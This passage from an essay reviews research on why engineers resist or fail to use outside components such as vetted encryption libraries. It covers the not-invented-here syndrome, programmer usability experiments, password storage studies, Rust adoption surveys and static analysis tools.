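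The resistance in this case was also selective. A senior life scientist said that colleagues were more than willing to take other people's information from papers, conferences and collaborations. They resisted admitting which problems they couldn't solve and handing those problems over. Few teams would feel threatened in that way by an encryption library. The hospital system's programmers probably don't see encryption as the point of their job, although the team's security expert might.

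### Long service on one project

An older study, Katz and Allen's *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (1980), found that staying on one project was associated with poorer work. It covered 50 project groups in the research laboratory of a large American corporation. On one random day a week for 15 weeks, the laboratory's professionals reported whom they had talked to about work. Nine managers used a seven-point scale to rate the projects they knew.

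Groups whose members had spent less than a year and a half on the project, on average, scored 4.29. Scores were between 4.8 and 4.9 for groups averaging from one and a half to five years, and fell to 4.07 for those averaging five years or more. Katz and Allen summarised this with the curve

*P* = 4.89 × *T*^0.27 × exp(−0.10*T*),

where *P* is performance and *T* is the members' average time on the project in years. The factor *T*^0.27 rises as people learn to work together, quickly at first and then more slowly. The exponential factor falls steadily. The two balance where 0.27/*T* = 0.10, so performance peaks at 2.7 years. The curve accounts for over 80% of the variation, but only in a moving average of the ratings, which had already smoothed away much of the scatter.

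Katz and Allen suggest that the falling factor may reflect not-invented-here syndrome, but concede that they haven't established its causes. Aging does not seem to explain it. Among the 30 groups whose members averaged at least two and a half years on the project, those with longer project tenure tended to perform worse (a correlation of −0.39). After controlling for time on the project, neither age nor years with the company had a significant negative association with performance. This fits the pattern at NASA, where length of service made no difference but moving between projects did.

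Long-serving groups also talked less with professionals outside the company (a correlation of −0.32). The study counted conversations but did not record how groups responded to particular outside solutions, so it doesn't show whether they rejected any. A group that loses touch with its field may never hear of a good library, in which case it belongs with the teams that never considered one.

Other details of the study also fit isolation better than contempt for outsiders. Contact with suppliers and customers did not fall with tenure. Members of long-serving groups also talked less to one another, although Katz and Allen had expected members to draw closer together if they felt their group had a monopoly on knowledge. Katz and Allen suggest that people had become more specialised or had settled into a routine. In the 12 development groups, less contact with other divisions of the same company,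 such as marketing and manufacturing, best accounted for the decline in performance.

The study covers a single laboratory and compares different groups at a single point in time, so it doesn't show any group getting worse. Because none of the ten longest-serving groups was among the high performers, Katz and Allen couldn't tell whether a long-serving group would have done better if it had kept up its outside contacts.

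### Measuring the attitude

To separate dislike from isolation, researchers need to measure the dislike itself. Engineers may not admit to it or even be aware of it. In 2017, Antons and colleagues published implicit measures of this attitude, which avoid asking engineers about it directly. An implicit association test times people while they sort words using two keys. If they are faster when a field of knowledge shares a key with unpleasant words than when it shares one with pleasant words, they presumably associate that field with something bad.

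Hannen and colleagues used such a test to check their own questionnaire, with management and mechanical engineering as the fields of knowledge. The two measures correlated at 0.44, so either one accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Someone who shows a negative attitude on one may well look neutral on the other.

For their main survey in 2016, Hannen and colleagues emailed 5,000 research professionals who had submitted solutions to other organisations' problems through an intermediary. They received usable answers about 565 projects, a response rate of 12%. Respondents each chose a recent project with an outside partner and rated the partner's information on six scales, such as trustworthy to untrustworthy and convincing to unconvincing. They also reported how much they had used the partner's knowledge and how well the project had gone.

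The average rating was 2.23 on a scale from 1 (most favourable) to 7 (most negative). People who volunteer solutions to strangers would be expected to give low ratings, but the averages that Hannen and colleagues quote from earlier studies are also on the favourable side of the midpoint. Two were 2.8 and 3.3 out of 7, and Antons and colleagues found 33.9 on a scale from 1 to 100. In a chemical company, the average was 2.42 in units with a culture of open innovation and 3.7 in units with a closed one. Strong dislike of outside knowledge appears to be a minority attitude. In the 2016 survey, 56 of the 565 ratings were well above the neutral point.

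Respondents with more negative ratings used less of their partner's knowledge. After controlling for experience, project complexity and other factors, a rating one standard deviation more negative was associated with about a third of a standard deviation less use (*b* = −0.338). Less use was in turn associated with less success. Multiplying the two associations gives a small loss of about 0.08 points on the seven-point success scale. The rating also had a larger direct association with success, of −0.22 points, that did not involve use.

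That direct association points to a problem with the measure. If a partner supplied bad data, a sensible engineer would call the information untrustworthy, use little of it and remember the project as a failure. The survey would record this engineer as having a not-invented-here attitude. Without an independent check on the quality of the information, the survey can't distinguish bias from good judgement, and part of the effect could come from partners who supplied bad information.

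Hannen and colleagues also examined perspective-taking, or trying to see the project from the partner's point of view, as a possible remedy that doesn't require changing the attitude. The association between a negative rating and use of the partner's knowledge weakened from −0.34 at average perspective-taking to −0.25 at one standard deviation above average, and strengthened to −0.43 at one standard deviation below. Perspective-taking was also associated with more use overall (*b* = 0.256). For a person one standard deviation above average in both negativity and perspective-taking, the terms add up to −0.338 + 0.256 + 0.090 = 0.008, which is almost exactly the average level of use.

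This does not show that training in perspective-taking would work. The researchers asked people what they had done on a past project and did not train anyone. One question on perspective-taking was about trying to understand the partner's viewpoints, and one question on use was about making sure to understand what the partner explained, so the two overlap. The moderating effect on project success was also barely distinguishable from zero, with a confidence interval from 0.0004 to 0.0389.

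The same researchers interviewed 32 research professionals, all of whom could recall at least one case in which the syndrome had done harm. Five described managing what colleagues learned about outside partners. One said when the source of a promising idea was likely to cause conflict, the firm held back some details until much later. These five evidently believe an idea's origin can count against it whatever its merits. They may be right, but the interviews don't show how the same ideas would have fared if everyone had known the source.

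### Rivals, suppliers and universities

Engineers respond differently to different outside sources. *In Search for the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome* (Hussinger and Wastyn, 2011) compared these sources in a sample of German manufacturing firms. It found internal resistance when a firm acquired knowledge from competitors, but not when the knowledge came from suppliers, customers or universities. Resistance to competitors' knowledge was most likely in successful firms.

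Difficulty of integration would, if anything, predict the reverse, because competitors make similar products and their knowledge should be among the easiest to integrate. Hussinger and Wastyn instead draw on social identity theory, which holds that people favour the groups they belong to. A good idea from a competitor suggests that one's own group is less expert than it thought, whereas one from a university does not. They argue that success strengthens the effect because employees identify more closely with a successful company.

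Some explanations are less psychological. A rival may hold patents or gain from a firm's dependence on its technology, which gives the firm reason for caution. Staff at a successful firm may resist a competitor's methods because their own are better. Still, the difference between sources is evidence against a general aversion to outsiders. It matters for AI companies because some of the alignment components available to them come from direct rivals. For the hospital team, the volunteers who maintain a free encryption library are much more like suppliers than competitors.

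Outside origin may even make a component more attractive. Menon and Pfeffer's 2003 paper *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* set out to explain a preference for outsiders. If people favor outsiders in some settings and insiders in others, outside origin alone is a poor guide to how a team will judge a component.

### How much outside code programmers accept

Programmers reuse a lot of other people's code. In *Code Reuse in Open Source Software Development*, Sojer and Henkel (2010) invited 7,500 developers on SourceForge, then the largest platform for open-source projects, to complete a survey. They received 686 responses and analysed the 624 from people who wrote code. They gave encryption from OpenSSL as an example of component reuse.

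On average, developers said that 30% of the functionality they had added to their main project came from existing code. The median was 20%, so some heavy users pulled the average up. Only 6% of developers had reused nothing. These figures are developers' own estimates, and about a tenth of those surveyed replied. Open-source developers may also be keener on sharing than people who write proprietary software, but Sojer and Henkel found no significant difference between paid developers and hobbyists.

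The developers' complaints were a poor guide to their behaviour. The most common was loss of control, with 81% agreeing that reuse makes a project dependent on other projects, for instance to fix bugs. Yet developers who felt this more strongly did not report less reuse. Sojer and Henkel suggest that the worry affects which code developers choose but has little effect on how much they reuse. A survey that only asked engineers for their objections would have ranked loss of control first and might have led a maintainer to work on the wrong problem.

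The availability of reusable code mattered more. 39% of developers said that very little existed for their project, and each additional point of agreement with that statement on a seven-point scale was associated with about 2.3 percentage points less reuse. Developers with larger personal networks in the open-source community reused more, presumably because friends could point them to good code and explain how it worked. This complements Katz and Allen's observations about isolation. Developers trained in reuse at a company also reused more, but those who had encountered the subject only at university did not.

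Developers who worked on their project for the difficult technical challenges, the survey's counterpart to NASA's problem solvers, also reported reusing less code. The association was modest, and it disappeared when Sojer and Henkel asked about future plans instead of past work. Simply enjoying writing code made no difference. So some engineers may refuse a component because it solves a problem they want to solve themselves, but still accept one that spares them a dull job.

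Haefliger and colleagues examined the code of their six open-source projects and counted 55 outside components totaling 16.9 million lines, nearly three times the projects' own 6 million. Developers almost always used these components unaltered. They took popularity as a sign of quality, reasoning that more users would have found and fixed more bugs. Of the components, 85% were in Debian, a large and actively maintained collection of free software.

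The interviewed developers also described practical obstacles to using outside components. One said that when maintainers kept changing a component, a project could copy the code or ask them to keep it stable. Maintainers would often agree, the developer said, because more users meant more help finding bugs. A music program written in Java had more trouble with an attractive audio library written in C, because the program's developers would have had to maintain the connection between the two languages themselves.

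Neither study counted refusals. A developer who takes 30% of a program's functionality from outside may have examined and rejected many more components than they used. High reuse therefore doesn't rule out bias in particular cases.

Two of the six projects, GNUnet and OpenSSL, had security at their core, but they differed in how they used outside code. GNUnet, an anonymous file-sharing system, took its encryption from two outside libraries, libgcrypt and OpenSSL itself. OpenSSL had about a million lines of code and reused a single outside component, for compressing data, while the word processor AbiWord reused 18. Caution might explain this, since a flaw in anything OpenSSL imports could become a flaw in every program that relies on it. But an encryption library also needs fewer ready-made parts than a word processor, which has to display fonts, check spelling and open several kinds of image.

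## Experiments with programmers

If programmers who use one encryption library write safer code than those who use another, the library may be the reason, or careful programmers may have chosen it. Researchers can separate these explanations by assigning a library to each programmer. They can also change only the instructions or the warnings, which nobody could do at NASA or in the surveys of open-source developers.

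### Five encryption libraries

In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues assigned each of 256 Python programmers one of five free encryption libraries. (An API is the set of calls through which a program uses a library.) Most participants programmed for a living, but three quarters had no security background. The researchers asked them to imagine an app for volunteers who document pollution or human trafficking in dangerous places and might have their devices seized.

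Some participants did symmetric tasks, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. They had to make a key, save it in a password-protected file, and encrypt and decrypt a text. Others did asymmetric tasks, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. This group also had to check a certificate, the file a website uses to prove its identity.

Two reviewers scored every solution, and a third settled disagreements. A solution counted as working if it ran and did the job. A working solution counted as secure only if every choice in it was acceptable, so one that used a good cipher with a fixed initialization vector (IV) was scored as insecure.

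The table gives the results for the symmetric tasks, with PyCrypto, the most popular of the five, as the baseline. Odds are successes divided by failures, so someone who succeeds three times in four has odds of 3.

| Library | Interface | Odds of a working solution, relative to PyCrypto | Odds that a working solution was secure, relative to PyCrypto | Users' rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
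| PyCrypto | Many choices | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| M2Crypto | Many choices | 0.26 | 2.2 | 34 |
| cryptography.io | Simple layer on top of a detailed one | 1.7 | 19 | 67 |
| Keyczar | Simple | 0.10 | 25 | 41 |
| PyNaCl | Simple | 1.6 | 11 | 67 |

Programmers wrote much safer code with the three libraries that had simple interfaces, mainly because those libraries removed dangerous choices. In PyCrypto, a programmer who doesn't specify a mode gets an insecure one, and 29 of its 41 users in the symmetric group encrypted the text with a fixed IV. The reviewers found no security errors in that task among users of the three simple libraries. One of the three, cryptography.io, includes the Fernet recipe that the hospital team could have used.

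Keyczar has a simple interface, but its users produced only 23 working solutions, although 18 of those were secure. They blamed the documentation, and one wrote, "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad." A team that gives up on Keyczar may well move to PyCrypto, which participants liked better but used less safely.

When the official documentation fell short, participants searched the web, and the security of their code then depended on what they found. Eleven PyCrypto users protected their stored key with DES, an obsolete cipher, and nine of them named the blog posts or forum answers they had consulted. None of the M2Crypto users chose a weak cipher, probably because the first search results for that library happened to use AES.

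Missing features also caused security problems. PyNaCl has a safe way to encrypt text, but the version tested had no function for turning a password into a key. Of the 29 people who used this vetted library for the symmetric tasks, 17 invented their own insecure method. Similarly, cryptography.io lost most of its security advantage in the asymmetric tasks, where participants had to leave its simple layer and use the lower-level "hazardous materials" layer. Certificate checks were the hardest task, with 22% of participants getting one to work and none of those checks being secure.

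In 78 of 396 cases (about 20%), participants believed their solution was secure when it wasn't, and this rate did not differ significantly between libraries. Some participants made this mistake even when using a vetted library, so a team that writes everything itself is unlikely to judge its work better. In the worked comparison of adopting and building, a team that underestimated its own chance of failure built a component it should have adopted.

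Some participants also did something close to refusing a library. People assigned to Keyczar or M2Crypto had about half the odds of finishing that PyCrypto users had, and Acar and colleagues excluded 26 people who completed the study without using their assigned library. Unpaid volunteers can quit more easily than employees, but these participants had no career or product to protect, and the libraries they gave up on were the ones with poor documentation.

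### Asking for password security

A website should scramble each password irreversibly with a hash function, store only the result, and compare scrambled versions at login. Before hashing, it should add a salt, a random value that differs for each user, so that an attacker can't look up common passwords in a ready-made table. The hash function should also be slow, so that guessing many passwords takes a long time. Free functions such as bcrypt do all of this.

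A group led by Alena Naiakshina at the University of Bonn tested whether programmers store passwords securely without being asked. They began with 20 computer science students in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) and extended the experiment to 40 the following year. The students wrote the registration page for a university social network. Half worked in Spring, a Java framework with a built-in helper for password storage, and half in plain Java, where they had to handle the hashing and salting themselves. The researchers asked half of the students to store passwords securely and didn't mention security to the rest.

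Of the 20 students who were not told to store passwords securely, none did, although some had Spring's helper available. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* reports that only two tried. Of the 20 who were told, 14 tried and 12 achieved some security. Among those 12, all but one of the Spring users scored 6 out of 7, while scores in plain Java ranged from 2 to 6. Spring's helper therefore made the result much more secure, but only for students who knew they were supposed to secure the passwords. Every student who succeeded had copied and pasted code.

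Many of the students who failed said they would have done better for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues tested this in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019) by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers, for €100 or €200 each, to finish the registration page of a photo-sharing site in plain Java. The main comparison excluded one freelancer who suspected a study. Of the 21 freelancers who were asked for security, 13 included some in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 who weren't asked.

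Even these figures are generous, because they count weak protection such as MD5, an outdated hash function, without any salt. When a freelancer sent in readable passwords, the researchers asked for secure storage and accepted anything that looked scrambled. The final versions fell into three groups:

| Method | Freelancers | Security score (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Function designed for passwords (bcrypt or PBKDF2) | 12 | 5 or 6 |
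| General-purpose hash function | 17 | 1 to 4 |
| Reversible encryption, or Base64, which anyone can decode | 14 | 0 |

The first group did well partly because bcrypt adds a salt automatically, while PBKDF2 requires the programmer to supply one. Only 3 of the 17 people in the second group added a salt. Some in the last group were quite confident. One freelancer who had used Base64, an encoding that uses no key, wrote, "It is very tough to decrypt."

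At least 16 of the 43 programmers had copied their security code from the web, sometimes with the original comments still in it. Seven of them had copied bcrypt or PBKDF2, seven had copied MD5 or a similar function, and two had copied reversible encryption. Vetted components commonly spread by copying, but so do weak ones, and the programmers often couldn't tell them apart.

The freelancers who left passwords readable did not reject bcrypt after examining it. Most of those who commented thought the client should have asked for security. This fits the explanation that the harm falls on others, since a leak would have hurt the site's users, who had no part in the contract. Security also meant extra work. Adding it after the client asked took a median of just over three hours, and one freelancer wanted another €20 for it. At €100, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted the job when it mentioned security,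 compared with 12 of 18 when it didn't. These numbers are small, but they suggest that freelancers considered the extra work when deciding whether to accept.

*On Conducting Security Developer Studies with CS Students* (2020) extended the comparison to developers employed by German companies. These developers did better than the students and the freelancers, but explicitly asking for security still had a significant effect.

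Web developers in a 2007 programming contest behaved similarly. According to Naiakshina and colleagues, Finifter and Wagner later examined the contestants' code and found that they almost never used the password-storage support built into their frameworks. Acar and colleagues cite the same analysis as showing that automatic protections improved security, while developers often forgot protections they had to switch on. A free component can therefore go unused even when it is already installed, if someone has to remember to use it.

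### Warnings inside a library

The maintainers of a library like PyCrypto can't easily remove its dangerous options, because existing programs depend on them. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, tried adding warnings instead. They changed PyCrypto so that programs using a weak cipher, mode or hash function still ran but printed a warning. The warning included the line at fault, an explanation of the risk, a safe replacement to paste in, and instructions for turning the warning off.

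The 53 participants did two of the tasks from the 2017 experiment, some with the altered library and some with the original. They did not know about the change. The altered library printed a warning in 11 cases, and in 8 of them the participant ended with secure code. With the original library, participants made mistakes that would have set off a warning in 22 cases, and only one of those ended with secure code. Overall, 51% of solutions were secure with the altered library and 27% with the original.

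The result depends on very few people. Five more participants saw a warning and then left the study. If all five had stayed and ignored the warning, the success rate would still have been 8 in 16, far above 1 in 22. Half of the insecure solutions, such as those with a fixed IV, triggered no warning because Gorski and colleagues had not written one for them.

Only three of the eight successful participants used the suggested code unchanged. The other five worked out a different safe version, so many programmers evidently need to know that something is wrong more than they need the answer. Participants had already chosen PyCrypto and received the advice without looking for it, so the experiment is good evidence about misuse but doesn't show whether warnings would persuade anyone to adopt a library in the first place. It also doesn't show how programmers respond after seeing the same warning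 many times, which the researchers left for a later field experiment.

### Porting a program to safer hardware

CHERI is a processor design that blocks memory errors in languages such as C. C programs find their data through pointers, which are addresses in memory. On a CHERI processor, each pointer also carries a record of the area of memory it can be used to access, and the hardware stops the program if it tries to use the pointer outside that area. Old C code can therefore get much of the protection of a memory-safe language without a rewrite. But some C programming habits no longer work. For example, if a program stores a pointer in an ordinary integer, the record is lost and the pointer becomes useless.

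CHERI's developers promise that most programs need only minimal changes. Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Not quite a piece of CHERI-cake*, gave nine C programmers an hour to adapt an 89-line program. The program produced two compiler warnings, and adapting it required changing the types of five variables. The participants had first read two guides of 43 and 33 pages, and the researchers turned away four other people who hadn't read them or couldn't explain the basics.

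All nine participants dealt with the first warning, but only one on the first attempt. Six dealt with the second, and the other three gave up. The second was harder because the program passed a pointer through several functions as an integer. If a participant corrected only the first function, the warning disappeared but the program still crashed, and the documentation contained little about the crash. Participants then changed things more or less at random. One said, "I'm charging around just hoping to change things!"

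Alhindi and Hallett call this "floundering" and distinguish it from ignorance. The participants could explain why CHERI flagged the code but couldn't work out the right change. Five also wrongly thought the program would run despite the warnings, just without the protection.

In a second task, the participants reviewed four proposed changes to other programs. Three of the changes were correct, but one was accepted by only three of the nine participants, another by four and the third by six. Two participants accepted the fourth change, which was wrong. Some participants approved a change because it used CHERI's own data types, which they associated with security.

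This is direct evidence that integration can take much more effort than a count of changed lines suggests. Five small edits took up to an hour, and a third of the participants failed to complete them despite being prepared, paid and willing. A company with a million lines of C could reasonably hesitate without being prejudiced against outside technology. With nine participants and no comparison group, the experiment can't give a reliable failure rate. The effort would probably fall with practice, since the participants explained CHERI more precisely at the end than at the start.

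### Help from an AI assistant

An AI assistant might remove some of these obstacles by finding the right component and writing the code that connects it. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) assigned 159 developers, recruited through a freelancing site, to work without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. The developers used Flask, a Python framework, to build part of a website where users could register, log in and keep a list of links. The instructions told everyone to pay attention to security.

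A solution earned one point for storing passwords properly and one for each of four common weaknesses it avoided. Among the 138 developers whose code worked, the average score was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with the paid version. The differences were not statistically significant. More experienced programmers tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.2).

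The exception was password storage, which was insecure in 19 of 47 solutions written without AI and 17 of 91 written with it. A solution counted as secure only if it used a recognised function such as bcrypt, so Gemini probably led some people to a vetted component. A few participants said it had helped them choose a hashing method. Others reported that it first proposed storing passwords in plain text, or wrote code for an old version of bcrypt. The researchers didn't record which libraries people used, and password storage was one of five measures they compared without separate significance tests, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

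About 95% of solutions were vulnerable to cross-site request forgery, with or without Gemini. In this attack, a hostile page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site where the visitor is logged in. Flask-WTF, a free add-on for Flask, provides a defence. Only four of the 138 developers mentioned defending against the attack, and none described it as a challenge, so most had probably not thought of it. Like Spring's password helper, an assistant that acts only on request can't be relied on to protect against attacks that developers don't think to ask about.

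People with no security experience gained the most. Their average rose from 1.80 without AI to 2.68 with paid Gemini, while the average for people with some experience rose only from 1.81 to 2.00. Jost and colleagues suggest that novices relied on Gemini's output more directly. Each of these subgroups had only 19 to 31 people. The paid product dated from 2024, and assistants have improved a lot since then, so the size of any benefit today could be quite different.

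As in the 2017 experiment, the developers were too optimistic. In all three groups, they rated the security of their own work between 5.2 and 5.5 out of 7 on average, even though a typical solution failed three of the five checks.

### Overvaluing one's own work

None of these experiments tested whether programmers prefer a component because they made it. The best-known experiments on whether people prefer things because they made them used boxes and folded paper. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) had some people assemble a plain IKEA storage box and gave others the same box ready-made. The builders bid an average of 78 cents to keep their box, and the others bid an average of 48 cents.

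In another experiment, people folded origami animals from instructions. They bid an average of 23 cents for their own work, while other people would pay only 5 cents for it. The other people offered 27 cents for animals folded by experts, so the beginners valued their own attempts almost as highly as others valued expert work. The effect depended on finishing the job, since people who had to stop before completing a box bid much less for it than people who completed one.

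Ariely also tried this with ideas (*The Upside of Irrationality*, 2010). He and his colleagues posed problems such as how a town could save water without strict rules, and asked people to rate possible solutions. Participants preferred their own. Their own ideas might have suited them better, so the researchers then gave some people a prepared solution with its words jumbled, which they only had to put back in order. These people still rated the solution more highly than people who had received the same sentence complete.

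If programmers react in the same way, a team that has finished its own encryption scheme will overrate it and be slow to replace it. This would help explain why teams keep home-made components. It would explain less about why they start building them, since at that point they have at most a plan to be attached to. The experiments with ideas are closer to that situation, but the participants had no stake in whether the town saved water. An engineer who will have to answer for a data leak has more reason to be objective but also more pride at risk, so the effect could be larger or smaller than in those experiments.

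None of the programming experiments described here varied who had supposedly written the library, so they can't settle how much attitude bias contributes.

### A short task and a lasting choice

The experiments provide much stronger evidence on usability, defaults and instructions. Random assignment rules out the possibility that better programmers chose the better library, and the differences were sometimes large, such as 1 in 22 programmers without a warning against 8 in 11 with one, or none of 20 without an explicit request against 12 of 20 with one. The experiments also show that programmers with no rivalry, promotion or product at stake still fail to use good free components.

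But the researchers had usually made the most important decision for the participants. Acar and colleagues point out that developers at the stage they studied have already recognised that they need encryption and chosen to use an existing library. The hospital team would first have to make those two decisions, then deal with the consequences through staff changes, new versions and audits. An experiment that lasts an afternoon leaves out the work of upkeep and the fear of losing control, both of which could make a team refuse a library that its programmers find easy to use.

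The participants were also unusual. Acar and colleagues got 256 results from 52,448 invitations, and the people who replied were more active on GitHub than average. The freelancers' work was the closest to ordinary commercial work, since nearly all of them believed they had a real client. But they worked alone on a new feature and had no responsibility for it after delivery.

That study also suggests that engineers' own accounts of what they do can be unreliable. In the questionnaire afterwards, 30 freelancers said they store passwords securely even if nobody tells them to, but 14 of them had first submitted an insecure version.

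## What developers say about memory-safe languages and security tools

Interviews and surveys can cover decisions that a short experiment cannot, such as whether a company with ten years of C++ code should start writing in Rust. But their results depend on what engineers remember, what they are willing to say and who agrees to talk, and most people who agree to talk about a protective tool already use it.

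### Bringing Rust into a company

*Benefits and Drawbacks of Adopting a Secure Programming Language* (Fulton, Chan and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews and a survey about Rust. The researchers interviewed 16 developers, most of them senior, who had used Rust at work or tried to introduce it. They found the first few through a longtime member of Rust's core team, and interviewees then suggested others. Many were Rust evangelists at their companies, and only one had failed to get an employer to adopt it. The researchers also surveyed 178 people through Rust forums and chat channels. Of these, 93% were using Rust at the time, about half of them for work.

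Even in this friendly sample, 41% of the survey participants reported pushback from teammates or managers, and 20% reported attempts at adoption that had failed. Those who knew of objections picked them from a list and could choose more than one:

| Objection at the company | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Rust is unfamiliar | 69% |
| It is hard to learn | 50% |
| The company doesn't want another language | 46% |
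| Rust programmers are hard to hire | 42% |
| There is a deadline to meet | 38% |
| Developers may become less productive | 29% |
| Rust may lack long-term development and support | 29% |
| It doesn't work well with the existing code | 27% |
| It doesn't fit the company's other development tools | 27% |
| Rust code may be hard to maintain | 23% |

Rust is hard to learn largely because of how it prevents memory errors. Each piece of data has exactly one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but at any moment it can have either one borrower that can change it or any number that can only read it. The compiler rejects programs that break these rules, including some that would have run safely. A quarter of the survey participants needed one to six months before they could easily write a program that compiled without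 frequent use of "unsafe" blocks, and 41% needed between a week and a month.

Rust's benefits come later in a project. 55% of respondents said Rust code took longer to get to compile than code in a language they knew well, but 89% said they then spent less time debugging it. 45% thought Rust was faster over the whole process, from starting a project to shipping it. When asked what they liked about Rust, 90% chose memory safety and 87% chose performance. A manager with a deadline this quarter could accept all of these figures and still refuse to adopt Rust, especially if only one employee knows it and might leave.

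The participants also gave advice on winning over a team. The most common suggestion in the survey was to start small. Others were to demonstrate a measurable improvement, choose a project that suits Rust, and become the expert who patiently helps everyone else. One interviewee recommended rewriting a piece of existing code in Rust, swapping it in, and only then telling colleagues, "You didn't even know." This addresses the worry about fitting Rust into the existing system, but it would also get around a prejudice, because colleagues see the program working before they know it uses Rust. If the approach succeeded, it would therefore be unclear whether the obstacle had been that worry or prejudice.

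One survey participant wrote that being friendly, helpful and humble usually works better than being "pushy, righteous, and evangelical", so some of the resistance may be to the advocates themselves. Little evidence supports any of this advice. Nearly all the interviewees had succeeded, and although a fifth of the survey participants reported failed attempts, the researchers didn't compare their tactics with those of successful advocates.

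Adoption was also often incomplete. Although 72% of survey participants had used unsafe blocks, only 28% reported a procedure for reviewing them. Many had good reasons to use them, such as calling code in another language, but the compiler's guarantee then depends on the programmer writing those blocks correctly.

### Surveys of people who already use Rust

The Rust Project's *2025 State of Rust Survey Results* (2026) covers a much larger and more recent survey, which 7,156 people completed in November and December 2025, but it was no better at reaching people who refused Rust. Masiero's *Rust developers criticize complexity and lack of support* gives percentages from the full report. The most common worry about Rust's future was that the technology industry would use it too little (42.1%), followed by the worry that it was becoming too complex (41.6%). Slow compilation was a problem for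 27.3%. A quarter said their company wanted to hire Rust developers, up from 19.6% in 2021, which may ease the old concern about finding them.

Almost half (48.8%) of respondents to the 2025 State of Rust Survey said their company made non-trivial use of Rust, compared with 45% a year earlier. The Rust Project's *Launching the 2025 State of Rust Survey* (2025) invited users and people who "have not yet used Rust but intend to one day", so the figure doesn't measure the share of companies that have adopted the language. If only developers at adopting companies answered, the survey could give the same results whether 90 of 100 companies that considered Rust adopted it or only 10 did.

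The Rust Project's *2024 State of Rust Survey Results* (2025) reports that about 92% of participants used Rust. The rest most often said they hadn't had the chance to try it, and about 31% of them gave its perceived difficulty as their main reason. Among former users, 36% cited factors outside their control, and 63% said they would consider using it again. But people who fill in a long questionnaire about a language they don't use probably like it much more than the average programmer who turned it down.

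*Lessons learned from the Rust Vision Doc process* (Matsakis, 2025) describes how a group working on a vision for Rust tried to find the language's sceptics. The group collected about 4,200 survey responses, held more than 70 interviews and went to a meetup for Python programmers. Only 18.5% of the survey respondents rated their comfort with Rust at 1 or 2 out of 5, and just a handful of those left contact details. Matsakis concludes that Rust's critics rarely follow its blog and have little wish to debate the language with "a bunch of Rust fanatics". The group still couldn't say which changes would unblock adoption in any particular field.

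### Firmware and other old C code

Engineers who maintain old C code are closer to the people these surveys miss. The TianoCore community maintains the open-source core of UEFI, the firmware that starts most computers before the operating system loads. An attacker who controls it can interfere with everything that runs afterwards. *An Empirical Study of the TianoCore Community* (Siavash, Boult and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13 members, with follow-up interviews of two, and found considerable interest in Rust but little adoption. Respondents worried about immature tools, the difficulty of connecting Rust to existing C code and their organisations' lack of expertise.

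A survey of 13 people can easily miss something. No respondent reported using CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for flaws, but Siavash and colleagues knew from their own contacts that some organisations in the community used it. If one person in ten used the tool, a random sample of 13 would contain no users about a quarter of the time (0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25). The three obstacles to Rust are more credible because engineers elsewhere describe them too.

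Participants at a 2024 meeting on government software, reported in *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (2025), said that translating old code by hand often costs too much and that no tool does it reliably. They also raised training, recruitment and performance as concerns. Some from the space industry said Rust tends to produce more errors than C under heavy radiation. This may be because Rust's checks catch corrupted values that a C program would go on using, but spacecraft designers may still prefer a program that keeps running.

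At both this meeting and one for industry a month later, people spoke well of memory-safe languages. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) records that every participant in the industry meeting agreed the languages could help with memory errors. Not-invented-here bias should make people think less of an outside technology, so this agreement is some evidence against that bias. However, people who attend meetings about software security are likely to favour such languages anyway. Praising a technology is also easier than adopting it, and the NASA engineers who only pretended to adopt outside solutions had praised them.

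### Scanners that raise false alarms

Static analysis tools scan source code for security flaws without running it, and many teams avoid or abandon them. *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (Wadhams, Izurieta and Reinhold, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on the subject. More than two-thirds mentioned false positives, or warnings about flaws that don't exist, nearly twice as many as mentioned the next most common problem, hard-to-read output. Time-consuming setup and the manual effort of fixing what the tool finds came after that.

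False positives can make a free tool take up a lot of developers' time. Suppose a scanner gives 100 warnings, of which 10 are real, and a developer spends 20 minutes on each warning. The work takes about 33 hours, or more than three hours for each real flaw. Developers who have been through this a few times may start to ignore the warnings, including the real ones.

The review counted papers rather than developers, and a well-known complaint will appear in many papers. It also searched for usability problems, and Wadhams and colleagues say that social and cognitive barriers, such as resistance to change, need further research. So the ranking is weak evidence of how important attitude is compared with false positives.

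Some independent evidence supports these complaints. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (Wadhams, 2024), a thesis that includes the same review, describes a study in which Nachtigall and colleagues tried out 46 of these tools themselves. More than half of the tools gave too little detail in their warnings, and over three-quarters gave poor suggestions for fixing the flaw. Wadhams also ran a trial at one organisation, sending the scanner's findings to the issue tracker that developers already used for their other work. The developers said this made them more willing to use the tool, but they were answering the system's designer, and their answers don't show that they kept using it.

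### Twelve developers and a browser protection

A Content Security Policy is a list, sent with a web page, of the places the browser may load scripts from. If the hospital team's website failed to filter a hostile script out of a comment, a good policy would stop the patient's browser from running it. Browsers provide this protection free, but a strict policy also blocks the site's own scripts if developers have written them directly into the page. Developers can move these scripts into separate files or mark each one with a random number that an attacker can't guess. They can also just add the keyword "unsafe-inline", but this lets all such scripts run, including the attacker's, so the policy then offers almost no protection against the attack.

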